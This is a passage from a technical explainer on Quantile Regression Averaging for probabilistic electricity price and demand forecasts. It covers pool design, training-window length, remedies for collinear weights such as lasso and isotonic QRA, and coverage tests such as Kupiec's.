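This result challenges the usual advice less than it seems to. Zaborowski and colleagues rescaled each distribution of in-sample errors to the standard deviation that the model predicted for new errors, which includes a correction for the number of fitted coefficients. The in-sample versions also had 72 more months of data, because the models needed six years of data before making their first out-of-sample forecast. For quantile regression, the method closest to QRA, the two kinds of error gave nearly the same average improvement across the three models, 3.21% in-sample and 3.23% out-of-sample. In rank-based tests, only its out-of-sample version significantly beat the software's bell curve for all three models.

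The models in this study are simple, and with only one forecast as input there are no combination weights to distort. Neural networks can fit their training data far more closely, so a pool that contains them needs out-of-sample forecasts. Rescaled in-sample errors are a reasonable choice for a single simple model with a short history, and they take much less computing time. Reconstructing the past forecasts multiplied the time by about 200, from 1.1 seconds to 3.3 minutes per series for ARIMA. A company that stored its forecasts when it issued them does not need to reconstruct them.

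### What makes a pool useful

A useful pool contains accurate forecasts whose errors differ. Suppose M unbiased forecasts each have errors with a standard deviation of 10 euros, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The error of their mean then has a variance of

100 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

At ρ = 0.9, two forecasts reduce the standard deviation to 9.7 euros, and adding more cannot bring it below 9.5. At ρ = 0.5, two forecasts reduce it to 8.7. Adding one model that works differently can therefore reduce the standard deviation more than adding any number of near copies.

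A forecast can improve the combination even if it is less accurate than the others. If one forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 10 euros and another's 12, the combination with the smallest error variance gives the less accurate forecast a positive weight whenever the correlation between their errors is below 10/12, or about 0.83. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weights are 0.68 and 0.32, and the standard deviation of the combined forecast's errors falls to 9.3 euros.

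Agrawal and O'Sullivan found both effects in British day-ahead prices for 2025. They combined a neural network with a quantile regression forest, which uses many decision trees to estimate quantiles from past prices under similar conditions. They then added LEAR, a linear model whose point forecasts they had already turned into quantiles with QRA.

| Forecast | CRPS (£/MWh) | 90% interval: coverage, all hours | Coverage, prices above £200 | Mean width (£/MWh) |
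|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 5.59 | 89.5% | 12% | 32.5 |
| Forest | 5.85 | 91.7% | 71% | 36.6 |
| LEAR | 6.52 | 89.3% | 6% | 37.4 |
| QRA on network and forest | 5.23 | 89.3% | 65% | 32.8 |
| QRA on all three | 5.14 | 90.0% | 65% | 32.8 |

The forest can reproduce price spikes from its training data, whereas the network's upper quantiles vary smoothly and rarely reach them. QRA typically gave the forest the larger weight in both tails and the network the larger weight in the centre. Adding LEAR, the weakest of the three, lowered the CRPS by another 1.8% but didn't improve coverage of the spikes.

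The spike figures are weak evidence on their own, because only 52 hours had prices above £200 and selecting hours by their outcome favours any forecast with a high upper limit. The Winkler score, which covers every hour, supports the same conclusion. For 90% intervals, it was 51.2 for the network, 47.8 for the forest and 44.1 for both combinations.

The models in a pool also need to stay the same, because each weight is fitted to a model's forecasts from the training window. In the earlier example with models A and B, the weight on B was 0.2 in the equation for the 0.2 quantile and 0.8 in the equation for the 0.8 quantile. Suppose B's supplier corrects a bias, which raises all of B's forecasts by 10 euros. The lower limit rises by 2 euros and the upper limit by 8, so the interval becomes 6 euros wider although nothing in the market has changed. The company can avoid this by running the new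 version of B over the whole training window and refitting the weights.

Missing forecasts cause a similar problem, since an equation with five inputs can't be evaluated when only four arrive. The company could keep a spare equation for each model that might fail, but covering every subset of five models takes 31 equations per quantile. Epidemic forecasters face this problem constantly because teams join and leave.

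### Sister forecasts

Few companies have access to several independent forecasting teams, but a company can create a pool of forecasts by varying one model. *Improving short term load forecast accuracy via combining sister forecasts* (Nowotarski, Liu and colleagues, 2016) defines sister forecasts as those from models with a similar structure but different processes for selecting variables. For example, one model might predict electricity demand from the last 12 hours of temperatures, and another from the last 24.

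The 2015 study of electricity demand in which QRA beat direct interpolation used eight sisters. Liu and colleagues chose the approach because it draws on decades of work on point forecasts and depends less on high-quality expert forecasts, which are rarely available for demand. Hong (2015), a co-author, described the concept as new to the field. In Liu, Liu and Hong's *Sister models for load forecast combination*, even a plain mean of four sisters had an error 2% to 10% lower than that of each sister alone.

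Forecasters of electricity prices often create sister forecasts by fitting one model to histories of different lengths. Serafin, Uniejewski and Weron applied QRA to these forecasts in *Averaging predictive distributions across calibration windows for day-ahead electricity price forecasting*. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* uses six histories, three of 56 to 112 days and three of about two years. One benchmark in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) averages the forecasts from all 673 lengths between 56 and 728 days. But very short histories don't suit every model. Agrawal and O'Sullivan dropped a version of LEAR fitted to 273 days because the model's 247 inputs gave it nearly as many coefficients as days, which made the fit unstable.

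Sister forecasts tend to make the same errors, and their similarity makes the weights hard to estimate. According to *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach*, extra inputs can reduce accuracy because each one adds estimation error and highly correlated forecasts add little new information.

The weights Wang and colleagues estimated for New England's total demand illustrate the problem. Their 13 models were five neural networks, four random forests and four sets of boosted trees, with different settings within each group. One of the forests had a weight of 0.54 at τ = 0.3, 0.26 at τ = 0.4 and zero at τ = 0.5. They attribute these jumps to the limits they placed on the weights and to fitting each quantile separately. Near-identical sister forecasts would make the jumps larger, because tiny differences in the data would then determine which one received the weight. Averaging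 the sister forecasts before the regression removes the need to choose between them.

### Point forecasts or quantiles as inputs

When its inputs are point forecasts, QRA can estimate the spread of prices only from past errors and the disagreement between models. Models that forecast quantiles also estimate how uncertain the next day's prices are. QRA can use these estimates by regressing prices on the models' 0.95 quantiles to get the combined 0.95 quantile, and doing the same at every other level. This requires the same number of coefficients as combining point forecasts.

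Wang and colleagues compared three sets of inputs, using nine quantiles from each of their 13 models. The first set was the mean of each model's quantiles, which resembles QRA on point forecasts. The second was all 117 quantiles, and the third was only the 13 at the level being forecast. On day-ahead demand for eight New England zones and their total, the differences between the sets were small. With no limits on the weights, the third set had the lowest pinball loss in five of the nine cases, and the other two sets in two cases each.

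In forecasts of hour-ahead demand for ten Irish households, the matching quantiles were the best choice of inputs for every household and the full set of 117 was the worst. Household demand is erratic, and those records covered less than 18 months, against four years for New England, so the equations with 117 inputs probably fitted a lot of noise. Even the matching quantiles had a higher loss than a plain mean of the models for eight of the ten households, though in New England they beat it in eight cases out of nine.

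### The South Australian study

Cornell, Dinh and Pourmousavi (2023), in *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices*, compared the two kinds of input in South Australia's electricity market, one of the most volatile in the world. The market sets a price every five minutes, and in 2021 prices could range from −1,000 to 15,100 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour. At each midnight from 2018 to 2021, the researchers forecast nine quantiles for every five-minute interval of the next 24 hours.

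Their pool had five models. One was a linear quantile regression on past prices, weather forecasts and time. Three were quantile regression forests fitted to one month, three months and one year of data. The fifth was a support vector machine, a nonlinear method that supplied only point forecasts. Before fitting, they replaced extreme spikes with the latest normal price. They also smoothed the models' forecasts and shifted them up or down according to the most recent errors.

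Ordinary QRA used the four medians and the point forecast as inputs. Q-QRA replaced the medians with the four models' quantiles at the level being forecast. Both were refitted every day on the previous month. The table gives the average pinball loss of the best single model at each level, and the percentage by which each combination's loss was higher (+) or lower (−) than that model's.

| Quantile level | Loss of best single model | QRA | Q-QRA |
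|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 9.87 | +1.3% | −2.8% |
| 0.05 | 11.36 | +1.4% | −1.9% |
| 0.25 | 17.90 | −1.2% | −2.5% |
| 0.50 | 20.99 | −2.7% | −2.7% |
| 0.75 | 20.31 | −2.7% | −3.1% |
| 0.95 | 14.49 | +1.0% | −1.7% |
| 0.975 | 12.67 | +1.5% | −1.5% |

Q-QRA beat the best single model at all nine levels. QRA beat it only at the four levels from 0.25 to 0.90 and did worse in the tails, evidently because the medians it combines contain too little information about extreme prices. At τ = 0.5 the two combinations have the same inputs, so their losses are identical. Over the whole distribution they differed only slightly, with a CRPS of 37.02 for Q-QRA and 37.17 for QRA, compared with 38.14 for the best single model.

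Cornell and colleagues also simulated ten households that used the price forecasts to schedule a home battery. They reported that Q-QRA saved the average household about 4 cents a week compared with QRA, and about $1.24 a week compared with the market operator's own forecasts.

Coverage fell short for every method and every interval:

| Interval | Linear | Forest, 1 month | Forest, 3 months | Forest, 1 year | QRA | Q-QRA |
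|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.9% | 42.0% | 45.4% | 46.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| 80% | 74.6% | 69.3% | 73.2% | 74.1% | 75.6% | 75.9% |
| 90% | 84.1% | 80.0% | 83.1% | 84.1% | 85.4% | 85.8% |
| 95% | 89.1% | 86.2% | 88.6% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 90.8% |

Combining the models closed only a small part of the gap between intended and actual coverage. Averaged over the day, the 95% interval from Q-QRA missed 9.2% of prices, nearly twice the intended 5%. Removing the spikes may explain part of the shortfall, because the fitted prices varied less than the test prices. Coverage was too high just after midnight, when the correction for recent errors helped most, and too low for the rest of the day.

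The British results show that a shortfall of this size isn't inevitable. A combination of only three models covered 90.0% of prices, using a record that began with six months of forecasts and grew through the year. The markets and methods differ too much to attribute the better coverage to the longer record alone.

### How long a record to use

QRA requires choosing how much history to use for fitting each forecasting model and how much to use for estimating the weights. In both cases, a longer history averages out more noise, but the estimates adapt more slowly when the market changes.

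Over the four years, the South Australian forest fitted to one year of data had a lower pinball loss than the one-month forest at all nine quantile levels. But around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, the one-month forest was consistently better at the median, until the one-year forest's data included enough of the new conditions later that year. Cornell and colleagues therefore kept both forests in the pool, so that the weights could shift towards the one-month forest after a change and back to the one-year forest in calmer periods.

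For the weights, the tails set the tightest limit on how short the window can be. A window of 60 days is expected to contain 3 prices below the 0.05 quantile, 180 days 9 and 700 days 35. In the simplest case, where QRA estimates one constant and the days are independent, the true probability of a price below the fitted quantile varies around 5% with a standard deviation of roughly

√(0.05 × 0.95 / n),

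where n is the number of days. This is 2.8 percentage points for 60 days, so a supposed 0.05 quantile could easily be the 0.02 or the 0.08 quantile.

Now suppose the market changed 60 days ago and the standard deviation of the forecast errors doubled from 10 to 20 euros. The last column of the table assumes bell-shaped errors and ignores sampling noise.

| Training window | Prices expected below the 0.05 quantile | Noise in the true probability | Share of prices below the limit after the change |
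|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 3 | ± 2.8 points | 5% |
| 180 days | 9 | ± 1.6 points | 13% |
| 700 days | 35 | ± 0.8 points | 19% |

In a stable market, the 700-day window is clearly the best of the three. After the change, prices fall below its lower limit almost four times as often as they should, because more than 90% of its days come from the calmer period. The 60-day window gives the right lower limit on average, but that limit depends on about three prices.

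Short windows work less well when the equation has more coefficients. With the company's five forecasts and a 60-day window, the six days on which the fitted 0.05 quantile equals the price determine the whole equation, and the price falls below the fitted quantile on at most three other days. A company that wants a short window so it can follow the market closely should therefore use fewer inputs or a less extreme quantile.

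Pooling the hours of the day is another way to get more data. Agrawal and O'Sullivan fitted one equation per quantile to all the hours together, which gave them about 4,400 pairs of forecasts and prices from the first six months. These pairs contain less information than 4,400 independent ones would, because a cold day or a failed power station affects many hours at once. Pooling also gives each model the same weight at 3 a.m. as at 6 p.m., which is a poor assumption if one model is good only at night.

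Forecasters of next-day prices have fitted their weights on records of very different lengths. Cornell and colleagues used one month, Lipiecki and Uniejewski used 364 days, and the record behind the British three-model combination had grown to about 18 months by the end of 2025. These choices come from different markets and pools, so they don't show which length is best. The company can test several lengths on its own past forecasts if it scores them on later days outside every window. It should repeat the test for each horizon. Outcomes arrive later at longer horizons, so even a short window contains older information.

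## Restraining the weights

Models that forecast the same price produce highly correlated forecasts, however long the training window. This collinearity makes it hard to estimate how much weight each forecast should get in a regression, so the weights can be large, opposite in sign and quite different from one month to the next.

### How near copies get extreme weights

Suppose forecasts A and B are nearly identical, and the fitted equation gives A a weight of +3 and B a weight of −2. Ignoring the intercept, two forecasts of 50 euros combine to 150 − 100 = 50 euros, the same as their mean. If A is 52 and B is 48, the result is 156 − 96 = 60 euros, 8 euros above the higher forecast.

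The expression 3A − 2B equals the mean of A and B plus 2.5 × (A − B). The mean varies a lot over a year, so the training window shows clearly how prices move with it, but the difference hardly varies. Changing the difference's coefficient from 2.5 to zero would barely alter the fitted quantile on any day in the window, so the total pinball loss would barely change.

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 euros, A − B has a standard deviation of 0.5 euros, and the window has 364 independent days. The usual large-sample formula for quantile regression then gives the coefficient on A − B a standard error of 1.3 at τ = 0.5, 2.2 at τ = 0.95 and 3.9 at τ = 0.99. The standard error is largest in the tails because few prices fall near an extreme quantile. Even if the true weights are equal, estimated weights of +3 and −2 are only slightly more than one standard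 error away at τ = 0.95.

On days like those in the window, the error in the limit is modest. A coefficient that is wrong by 2.2, multiplied by a typical difference of 0.5 euros between A and B, moves the limit by 1.1 euros. If A and B usually differed by 5 euros, the standard error would be 0.22 and the limit would still move by 1.1 euros. Each extra forecast therefore adds about the same amount of noise whether or not it resembles the others, but a near copy adds almost no information. With 25 forecasts, the noise from the 24 extra coefficients has a standard deviation of about 5.4 euros, in a limit that should lie 16.4 euros above the mean forecast. The error is much greater if the relation between A and B changes after the fit, as on the day when they were 52 and 48.

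A negative weight can reduce the error of a combined forecast. If two forecasts have error standard deviations of 10 and 12 euros and a correlation of 0.95, the weights that minimize the error variance are about 1.9 and −0.9, and the combined forecast has an error standard deviation of 9.4 euros. But if the correlation is really 0.90, the same weights give 10.4 euros, which is worse than the first forecast alone. Restraining the weights gives up some possible gains to protect against errors in the estimated correlation.

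The problem also occurs in finance, where risk managers forecast Value-at-Risk, a loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability. Bayer (2018), in *Combining Value-at-Risk forecasts using penalized quantile regressions*, attributes the poor performance of unrestrained quantile regression to unstable weights on correlated forecasts. One precaution is to give QRA only two or three different forecasts. Uniejewski (2023), in *Forecasting wholesale electricity prices to support decision-making in power companies*, calls this a serious limitation because nobody can tell which forecasts are good until the prices are known.

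### Averaging the forecasts first

The simplest remedy is to average the pool and use the average as the only input. Marcjasz, Uniejewski and Weron (2020), in *Probabilistic electricity price forecasting with NARX networks*, introduced this method as the Quantile Regression Machine (QRM). If f̄ is the average forecast, the equation is

Q(τ) = β0(τ) + β1(τ) × f̄.

Each quantile needs two coefficients, however many forecasts are in the pool. The regression does not estimate a separate weight for each forecast, so weights such as +3 and −2 cannot occur.

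Serafin and colleagues compared QRM with full QRA using six near-identical forecasts for each hour, made by fitting one price model to histories of 56, 84, 112, 714, 721 and 728 days. QRM used a weighted average of the six, with more weight on histories whose forecasts had performed well the day before. The tests covered Nord Pool prices from 27 December 2016 to 31 July 2018 and prices in the Commonwealth Edison zone of the PJM market from 5 April 2016 to 2 April 2018.

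They tried every training window from 14 to 364 days. In both markets QRM had a lower pinball loss than QRA at every length, but the gap narrowed as the window grew, which suggests that much of QRA's disadvantage came from estimating seven coefficients instead of two. QRM also ran nearly three times as fast.

Serafin and colleagues also avoided choosing a single training window by fitting QRM on several windows and averaging the probabilities from the resulting distributions. One of the two best sets combined windows of 14, 21 and 28 days with windows of 308, 336 and 364 days. This set was significantly more accurate than most of the alternatives in both markets.

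The drawback of averaging first is that QRM's intervals don't reflect disagreement between the models. In the earlier example with power-station outages, QRA's 60% interval runs from 60 to 71 euros when models A and B both forecast 65, and from 57 to 74 when A forecasts 60 and B forecasts 70. The mean is 65 on both days, so QRM would give the same interval for an ordinary day and an outage day. Averaging first therefore works better when models differ by chance than when they differ because they contain different information.

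### Principal components

Principal component analysis can keep some of the disagreement between forecasts without giving each one its own coefficient. The first component is the weighted sum of the forecasts that varies most, under a fixed limit on the size of the weights. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most, under the same limit, among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components. When the forecasts are nearly identical, the first component is close to a multiple of their average, and later ones describe the main patterns of disagreement, such as the gap between models fitted to short and long histories.

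Factor QRA replaces the M forecasts with the first K components, F1 to FK:

Q(τ) = β0(τ) + β1(τ) × F1 + … + βK(τ) × FK.

Maciejowska, Nowotarski and Weron (2014) introduced the method in *Probabilistic forecasting of electricity spot prices using Factor Quantile Regression Averaging* to avoid choosing models by hand. They extracted one component from 32 models of British half-hourly prices, and compared the method with QRA on five of those models and with a single autoregressive model. The test year was 2012, and both combinations used a 184-day training window.

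| Method | Coverage, 50% interval | Coverage, 90% interval | Mean width, 90% interval (£/MWh) | Winkler score, 50% | Winkler score, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single autoregressive model | 44.39% | 83.83% | 16.04 | 14.87 | 27.66 |
| QRA, five models | 45.67% | 85.07% | 15.94 | 13.72 | 25.40 |
| Factor QRA, 32 models | 46.65% | 86.84% | 16.91 | 14.04 | 25.11 |

Factor QRA had the best coverage, though it still fell short of both targets. Maciejowska and colleagues suggest that prices were more volatile in the test year than in the training data. Factor QRA improved on QRA's coverage, but its 90% intervals were 6% wider. Its Winkler score was 1% better for 90% intervals and 2% worse for 50% intervals. Its main benefit was therefore that nobody had to pick the models by hand to get similar results.

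The gain was probably so small because there was only a single component. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* points out that one component representing the average level of the forecasts makes the method equivalent to QRM. The hybrid version extracts up to six components from 673 forecasts, one for each history length from 56 to 728 days. It chooses the number of components using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit but penalises each extra coefficient.

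The hybrid method also standardises the data. For each hour, it subtracts the mean of the 673 forecasts from every forecast and from the price, then divides the results by the forecasts' standard deviation. It fits the quantiles on this scale and converts them back to euros. For example, if the standardised limits are −4 and +4, the interval reaches 8 euros either side of the mean forecast when the standard deviation is 2 euros, and 16 euros when it is 4 euros. The interval therefore widens when the forecasts disagree more, but it can become far too narrow on a day when they all happen to agree.

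Standardisation improved coverage more than the components did. On German day-ahead prices from 29 June 2017 to 31 December 2023, the standardised versions had coverage closest to the target for nearly all intervals. Without standardisation, the factor methods were not much better than QRA or QRM on six forecasts. For 98% intervals, the standardised versions passed a test of coverage and of clustering in the misses for 19 of the 24 hours, while QRA and QRM passed for none. No method passed for any hour at 50% or 80%. In simulated battery trading on the same forecasts, the most profitable method varied with the market and the period, so better coverage did not reliably bring higher profits.

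### A penalty on large weights

A lasso penalty keeps every forecast available but charges for using it. The name stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". Instead of the total pinball loss alone, the regression minimises

total pinball loss + λ × (|β1| + |β2| + … + |βM|),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The absolute values of +3 and −2 sum to 5, so those weights cost 5λ. Two weights of 0.5 cost only λ. The extreme pair can win only if it reduces the pinball loss in the training window by more than 4λ.

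The penalty also removes forecasts, because a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero would reduce the pinball loss by more than λ per unit of weight. The choice among nearly identical forecasts can be arbitrary. If two forecasts are identical, weights of 1 and 0 have the same penalty and the same loss as two weights of 0.5. A ridge penalty, which adds the squares of the weights, is smaller for the equal split, at 0.5 rather than 1. An elastic net combines the two penalties, and Bayer used all three on Value-at-Risk forecasts for stocks in the Dow Jones index.

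Too strong a penalty makes the predicted quantile respond too little to the forecasts. In the extreme case, every weight is zero and only the intercept remains, so the prediction is a quantile of past prices, whatever the models predict for tomorrow. Coverage in the training window would still look right, because the penalty doesn't apply to the intercept.

Uniejewski and Weron (2019) introduced lasso QRA in *Regularized Quantile Regression Averaging for probabilistic electricity price forecasting* and tested it on Polish and Nordic prices. Their pool had 25 forecasts from one model, fitted to histories of eight weeks to two years. They tried 20 values of λ and chose among them automatically, using either BIC or cross-validation, which scores each value on days left out of the fit. Uniejewski reports that lasso QRA's pinball loss was about 2% to 3% lower than that of the QRA-based benchmarks,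 depending on the market.

Uniejewski writes that the lasso overcame plain QRA's tendency to make intervals too narrow, but *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*, by the same researcher, describes the problem as not completely solved.

Choosing λ also takes time. Lipiecki and Uniejewski fitted each of their 2,376 daily equations with 20 values of λ, for a total of 47,520 fits. That took about 10 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for plain QRA. This is acceptable for one daily forecast, but a five-year test repeats the work more than 1,800 times.

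### Non-negative weights that sum to one

Constrained QRA requires every weight to be zero or more and all the weights to sum to one, with no penalty to choose. Wang and colleagues, who proposed it for electricity demand, also left out the intercept, so the quantile forecast is a weighted average of the inputs and cannot lie outside their range.

These constraints also remove some forecasts by giving them zero weight. They act like a lasso with a fixed limit on the sum of absolute weights, because non-negative weights that sum to one have absolute values that sum to one. Giving one model more weight therefore means giving others less. In the equations for New England's total demand, only four to seven of the 13 models had a weight above zero at each quantile level.

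For the New England series, Wang and colleagues fitted the weights on data from 2015 and tested them on 2016. Using the models' forecasts of the matching quantile as inputs, they reported a pinball loss 4.39% lower, on average, than the best single model's. The losses they published for the nine series imply a slightly smaller reduction of 4.1%. By those figures, a plain mean of the models reduced the loss by 2.3% and unrestricted weights on the same inputs reduced it by 3.2%, so more than half of the improvement came from combining the models rather than from fitting the weights.

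The constraints mattered more for the ten Irish households, where unrestricted weights had mostly done worse than a plain mean. Constrained weights beat the plain mean for eight of the ten, although the average improvement was less than 1%. For one household, the best single model still beat every combination.

The same constraints can make a combination of point forecasts much less accurate. The highest of the company's five forecasts is 54 euros, so no weighted average of them can exceed 54, even if the 0.95 quantile should be 65. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the problem using the mean of each model's quantiles as input. For New England's total demand, the constraints raised the pinball loss by 29%, from 276.4 to 356.5, which was worse than the best single model's loss of 288.6.

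Even when the inputs are quantiles, the combination cannot correct an error that all the models share. If every model's 0.9 quantile is 5 euros too low, so is every weighted average of them. An intercept would correct the shared error and restore the guarantee of correct coverage inside the training window.

### Non-negative weights with a free intercept

Isotonic QRA, which Lipiecki and Uniejewski introduced in 2025, keeps only the rule against negative weights. The weights need not sum to one and the intercept can take any value, so a quantile can lie far outside the range of the point forecasts. Raising one forecast can never lower the quantile, which is why the method is called isotonic. The rule doesn't keep the quantiles at different levels in order, so they can still cross and may need sorting.

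The rule makes the regression easier to solve because isotonic QRA drops the negative part of each weight from the linear program. For Lipiecki and Uniejewski's pool, this reduces the number of unknowns from 780 to 755. Isotonic QRA also has no λ to choose. It took about 20 seconds to produce a day's forecasts, compared with 30 for plain QRA and 10 for QRM.

Lipiecki and Uniejewski compared the methods on German day-ahead prices from 2020 to 2024, using their pool of 25 near-identical neural networks. The table shows the average pinball loss of each interval's two limits.

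| Method | 80% interval | 90% interval | 96% interval | 98% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QRA | 4.227 | 2.760 | 1.566 | 1.088 |
| QRM | 4.055 | 2.603 | 1.389 | 0.855 |
| Lasso QRA | 3.853 | 2.416 | 1.266 | 0.788 |
| Isotonic QRA | 3.864 | 2.427 | 1.273 | 0.781 |

Isotonic QRA reduced plain QRA's loss by 9% for 80% intervals, 12% for 90% intervals and 28% for 98% intervals. The improvement is largest in the tails, where unrestrained weights are least certain. Lasso QRA did better than isotonic QRA by about half a percent or less for 80%, 90% and 96% intervals, and slightly worse for 98% intervals, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Both methods gave nonzero weights to an average of about three or four of the 25 forecasts.

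Averaging the forecasts first, as QRM does, removed much of the loss, but lasso QRA and isotonic QRA improved on QRM for every interval. Because the researchers sorted the 25 forecasts each day, the lowest and highest carried information about disagreement that QRM discards. The advantage over QRM varied over time. It almost vanished in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted energy markets. The pinball loss that year, averaged over 99 levels, was 11.01 for QRM, 11.00 for lasso QRA and 11.01 for isotonic QRA, against 11.76 for plain QRA. In 2024 isotonic QRA was significantly better than the other three methods.

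The rule against negative weights limits how much an interval can widen when forecasts disagree. Suppose two forecasts have a mean of 50 euros and the gap between them grows while the mean stays the same. If the weights sum to one, the upper limit can rise by at most 50 cents for each extra euro of gap, and the lower limit can fall by at most 50 cents. The interval therefore widens by no more than the gap does. If the real uncertainty grows faster, as it may when the forecasts are near copies and understate it, only negative weights can widen the interval enough. The German results suggest that the rule did little harm for that pool, but they come from one market and one kind of neural network, so they are weaker evidence for pools of different models.

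### Smoothing the loss

Smoothing QRA changes the penalty for errors and leaves the weights free. It replaces each price in the training window with a bell curve centred on that price, and averages the pinball loss over the curve. The standard deviation of the curve is the bandwidth, H. For an error e, the price minus the fitted quantile, the smoothed loss is

H × φ(e/H) + e × (τ − Φ(−e/H)),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the probability of a value below the stated point. As H approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary pinball loss.

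Smoothing widens the intervals because the regression is in effect fitted to prices with extra noise added. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* sets H to 1.06 times the standard deviation of the fitted errors, or their interquartile range if that is smaller, divided by the fifth root of the number of days. With bell-shaped errors, a standard deviation of 10 euros and a window of 182 days, H is about 3.7 euros, and the noisy prices have a standard deviation of 10.7 euros around the forecast. A 90% interval then reaches 17.6 euros either side of the forecast instead of 16.4. If the narrower interval would have covered 90% of prices, the wider one covers 92%.

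The test used German and Spanish day-ahead prices from 29 June 2017 to 31 December 2023. The pool had five forecasts from one model, each using a different mathematical transformation to dampen price spikes. The test compared QRA, QRM and a third method, which runs a separate quantile regression on each forecast and then averages the probabilities from the five distributions. In the table, the German figure comes first in each pair.

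| Method | Coverage, 50% interval | Coverage, 90% interval | Average pinball loss (€/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 47.3%, 47.1% | 87.0%, 86.9% | 5.856, 3.716 |
| QRA | 45.0%, 45.3% | 84.1%, 84.0% | 5.869, 3.727 |
| QRM | 45.9%, 46.8% | 85.5%, 85.9% | 5.805, 3.700 |
| Separate regressions | 46.8%, 47.6% | 86.2%, 86.7% | 5.785, 3.681 |
| Smoothed QRA | 48.4%, 48.6% | 86.7%, 87.0% | 5.844, 3.713 |
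| Smoothed QRM | 49.5%, 50.1% | 87.6%, 88.0% | 5.791, 3.691 |
| Smoothed separate regressions | 50.4%, 50.8% | 88.1%, 88.6% | 5.782, 3.679 |

Smoothing raised the coverage of QRA's 90% intervals by 2.6 percentage points in Germany and 3.0 in Spain, but every method still covered less than 90%. Smoothing hardly changed the pinball loss. In Germany, it reduced the loss by 0.4%, while averaging the forecasts beforehand reduced it by 1.1%. Plain QRA had a higher loss and lower coverage than historical simulation, which estimates no weights, so fitting weights made the intervals worse for this pool.

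In a simulation of battery trading on the same prices, QRA and smoothed QRA were consistently the least profitable forecasting methods. Smoothing partly corrects intervals that are too narrow, but it doesn't address collinearity directly, and weights of +3 and −2 remain possible. It is better used alongside QRM or separate regressions than in place of them. Smoothing also requires a bandwidth, which is set here only by a rule of thumb.

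### Matching the remedy to the pool

None of these studies compared all six remedies on the same pool, so choosing among them depends partly on how they work. The tests covered only next-day and next-hour forecasts, and the best amount of restraint may change with the horizon. A company can use the table to choose which remedy to try first, then compare it with a plain mean of the models' forecasts.

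| Pool | Remedy to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three accurate forecasts from different kinds of model | Plain QRA | Unstable weights if the forecasts become more alike |
| A few versions of one model, with a short training window | QRM, with smoothing if the intervals are too narrow | No response to disagreement between the versions |
| Dozens of near copies, with about a year of past forecasts | Isotonic QRA | Too little widening when disagreement signals much greater uncertainty |
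| Dozens of forecasts of uneven quality, with time to tune the penalty | Lasso QRA | Arbitrary choices among near copies, and a weak response to the forecasts if λ is too large |
| Hundreds of versions of one model | Factor QRA on standardised forecasts | Very narrow intervals when all the versions agree |
| Models that supply their own quantiles | Constrained QRA on the matching quantiles | No correction of errors that all the models share, unless the equation has an intercept |

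## Checking whether the intervals are calibrated

Whichever remedy the company tries, it needs to check the intervals on days not used in the fit. The usual order is to check calibration first and sharpness second. In *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010) give a practical reason for this order: a score alone does not show whether a forecast did well because of its calibration or its sharpness.

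### Empirical coverage

The first check is to count hits. In the earlier example, the company's 90% intervals contained 83 of the last 100 prices. The shortfall of seven points could be a fault or bad luck. If the days are independent and the true coverage is c, empirical coverage over n days has a standard deviation of

√(c × (1 − c) / n).

For a true coverage of 90% and 100 days, this is 3 percentage points, so 83% is more than two standard deviations too low.

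In a short test, chance alone can move the measured coverage several points away from the true coverage. Over 114 days, the length of the first QRA study, the measured coverage of a perfectly calibrated 90% interval has a standard deviation of 2.8 points and would fall between roughly 84% and 96% in 19 tests out of 20. Narrowing that range to one point either side of 90% would take about 3,460 days, or more than nine years.

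### Misses on each side

About 5% of prices should fall beyond each limit of a 90% interval. If 4 of the company's 17 misses were below the interval and 13 above, the lower limit is about right and the upper limit is too low. Widening the interval equally on both sides would then correct the total number of misses but make the lower limit too low.

In the South Australian study, Cornell and colleagues tested each of their nine quantiles separately for every five-minute period of the day. The higher quantiles generally passed more often than the lower ones, which shows why the upper and lower sides of a prediction interval need separate checks.

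### The Kupiec test

Kupiec (1995) turned the comparison of intended and actual misses into a formal test. If α is the intended share of misses and m is the number of misses in n days, the test statistic is

LR = 2 × [m × ln(m / (α × n)) + (n − m) × ln((n − m) / ((1 − α) × n))].

The statistic is zero when the share of misses is exactly α, and it grows as the share moves away from α. For a calibrated interval and a long test, it exceeds 3.84 (the 5% critical value) one time in 20 and 6.63 (the 1% critical value) one time in 100.

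With 17 misses in 100 days and α = 0.1, LR is 4.60, so the company's interval fails the test at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Testing each limit separately, with α = 0.05, gives an LR of 0.2 for the lower limit and 9.5 for the upper one, so the upper limit is clearly the faulty one.

Passing the test is weak evidence of calibration when the test period is short. Over 114 days, a 90% interval passes at the 5% level with 6 to 18 misses. An interval with true coverage of only 84% would fail less than half the time.

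### Clustered misses

The Kupiec test assumes that misses are independent, as *On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024) notes. It therefore gives the same result for ten misses scattered over a season as for ten in a row, although the second case would be much more dangerous for a company with limited cash. Christoffersen (1998) added a test for such clusters, which checks whether a miss is more likely on the day after another miss.

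The version in *Data-Driven Risk Measurement by SV-GARCH-EVT Model* (2022) needs four counts of consecutive days. Let n00 be the number of hits followed by a hit, n01 hits followed by a miss, n10 misses followed by a hit and n11 misses followed by a miss. The miss rate is π0 = n01/(n00 + n01) after a hit, π1 = n11/(n10 + n11) after a miss, and π overall. The statistic is

LR = −2 × ln[(1 − π)^(n00 + n10) × π^(n01 + n11) / ((1 − π0)^n00 × π0^n01 × (1 − π1)^n10 × π1^n11)].

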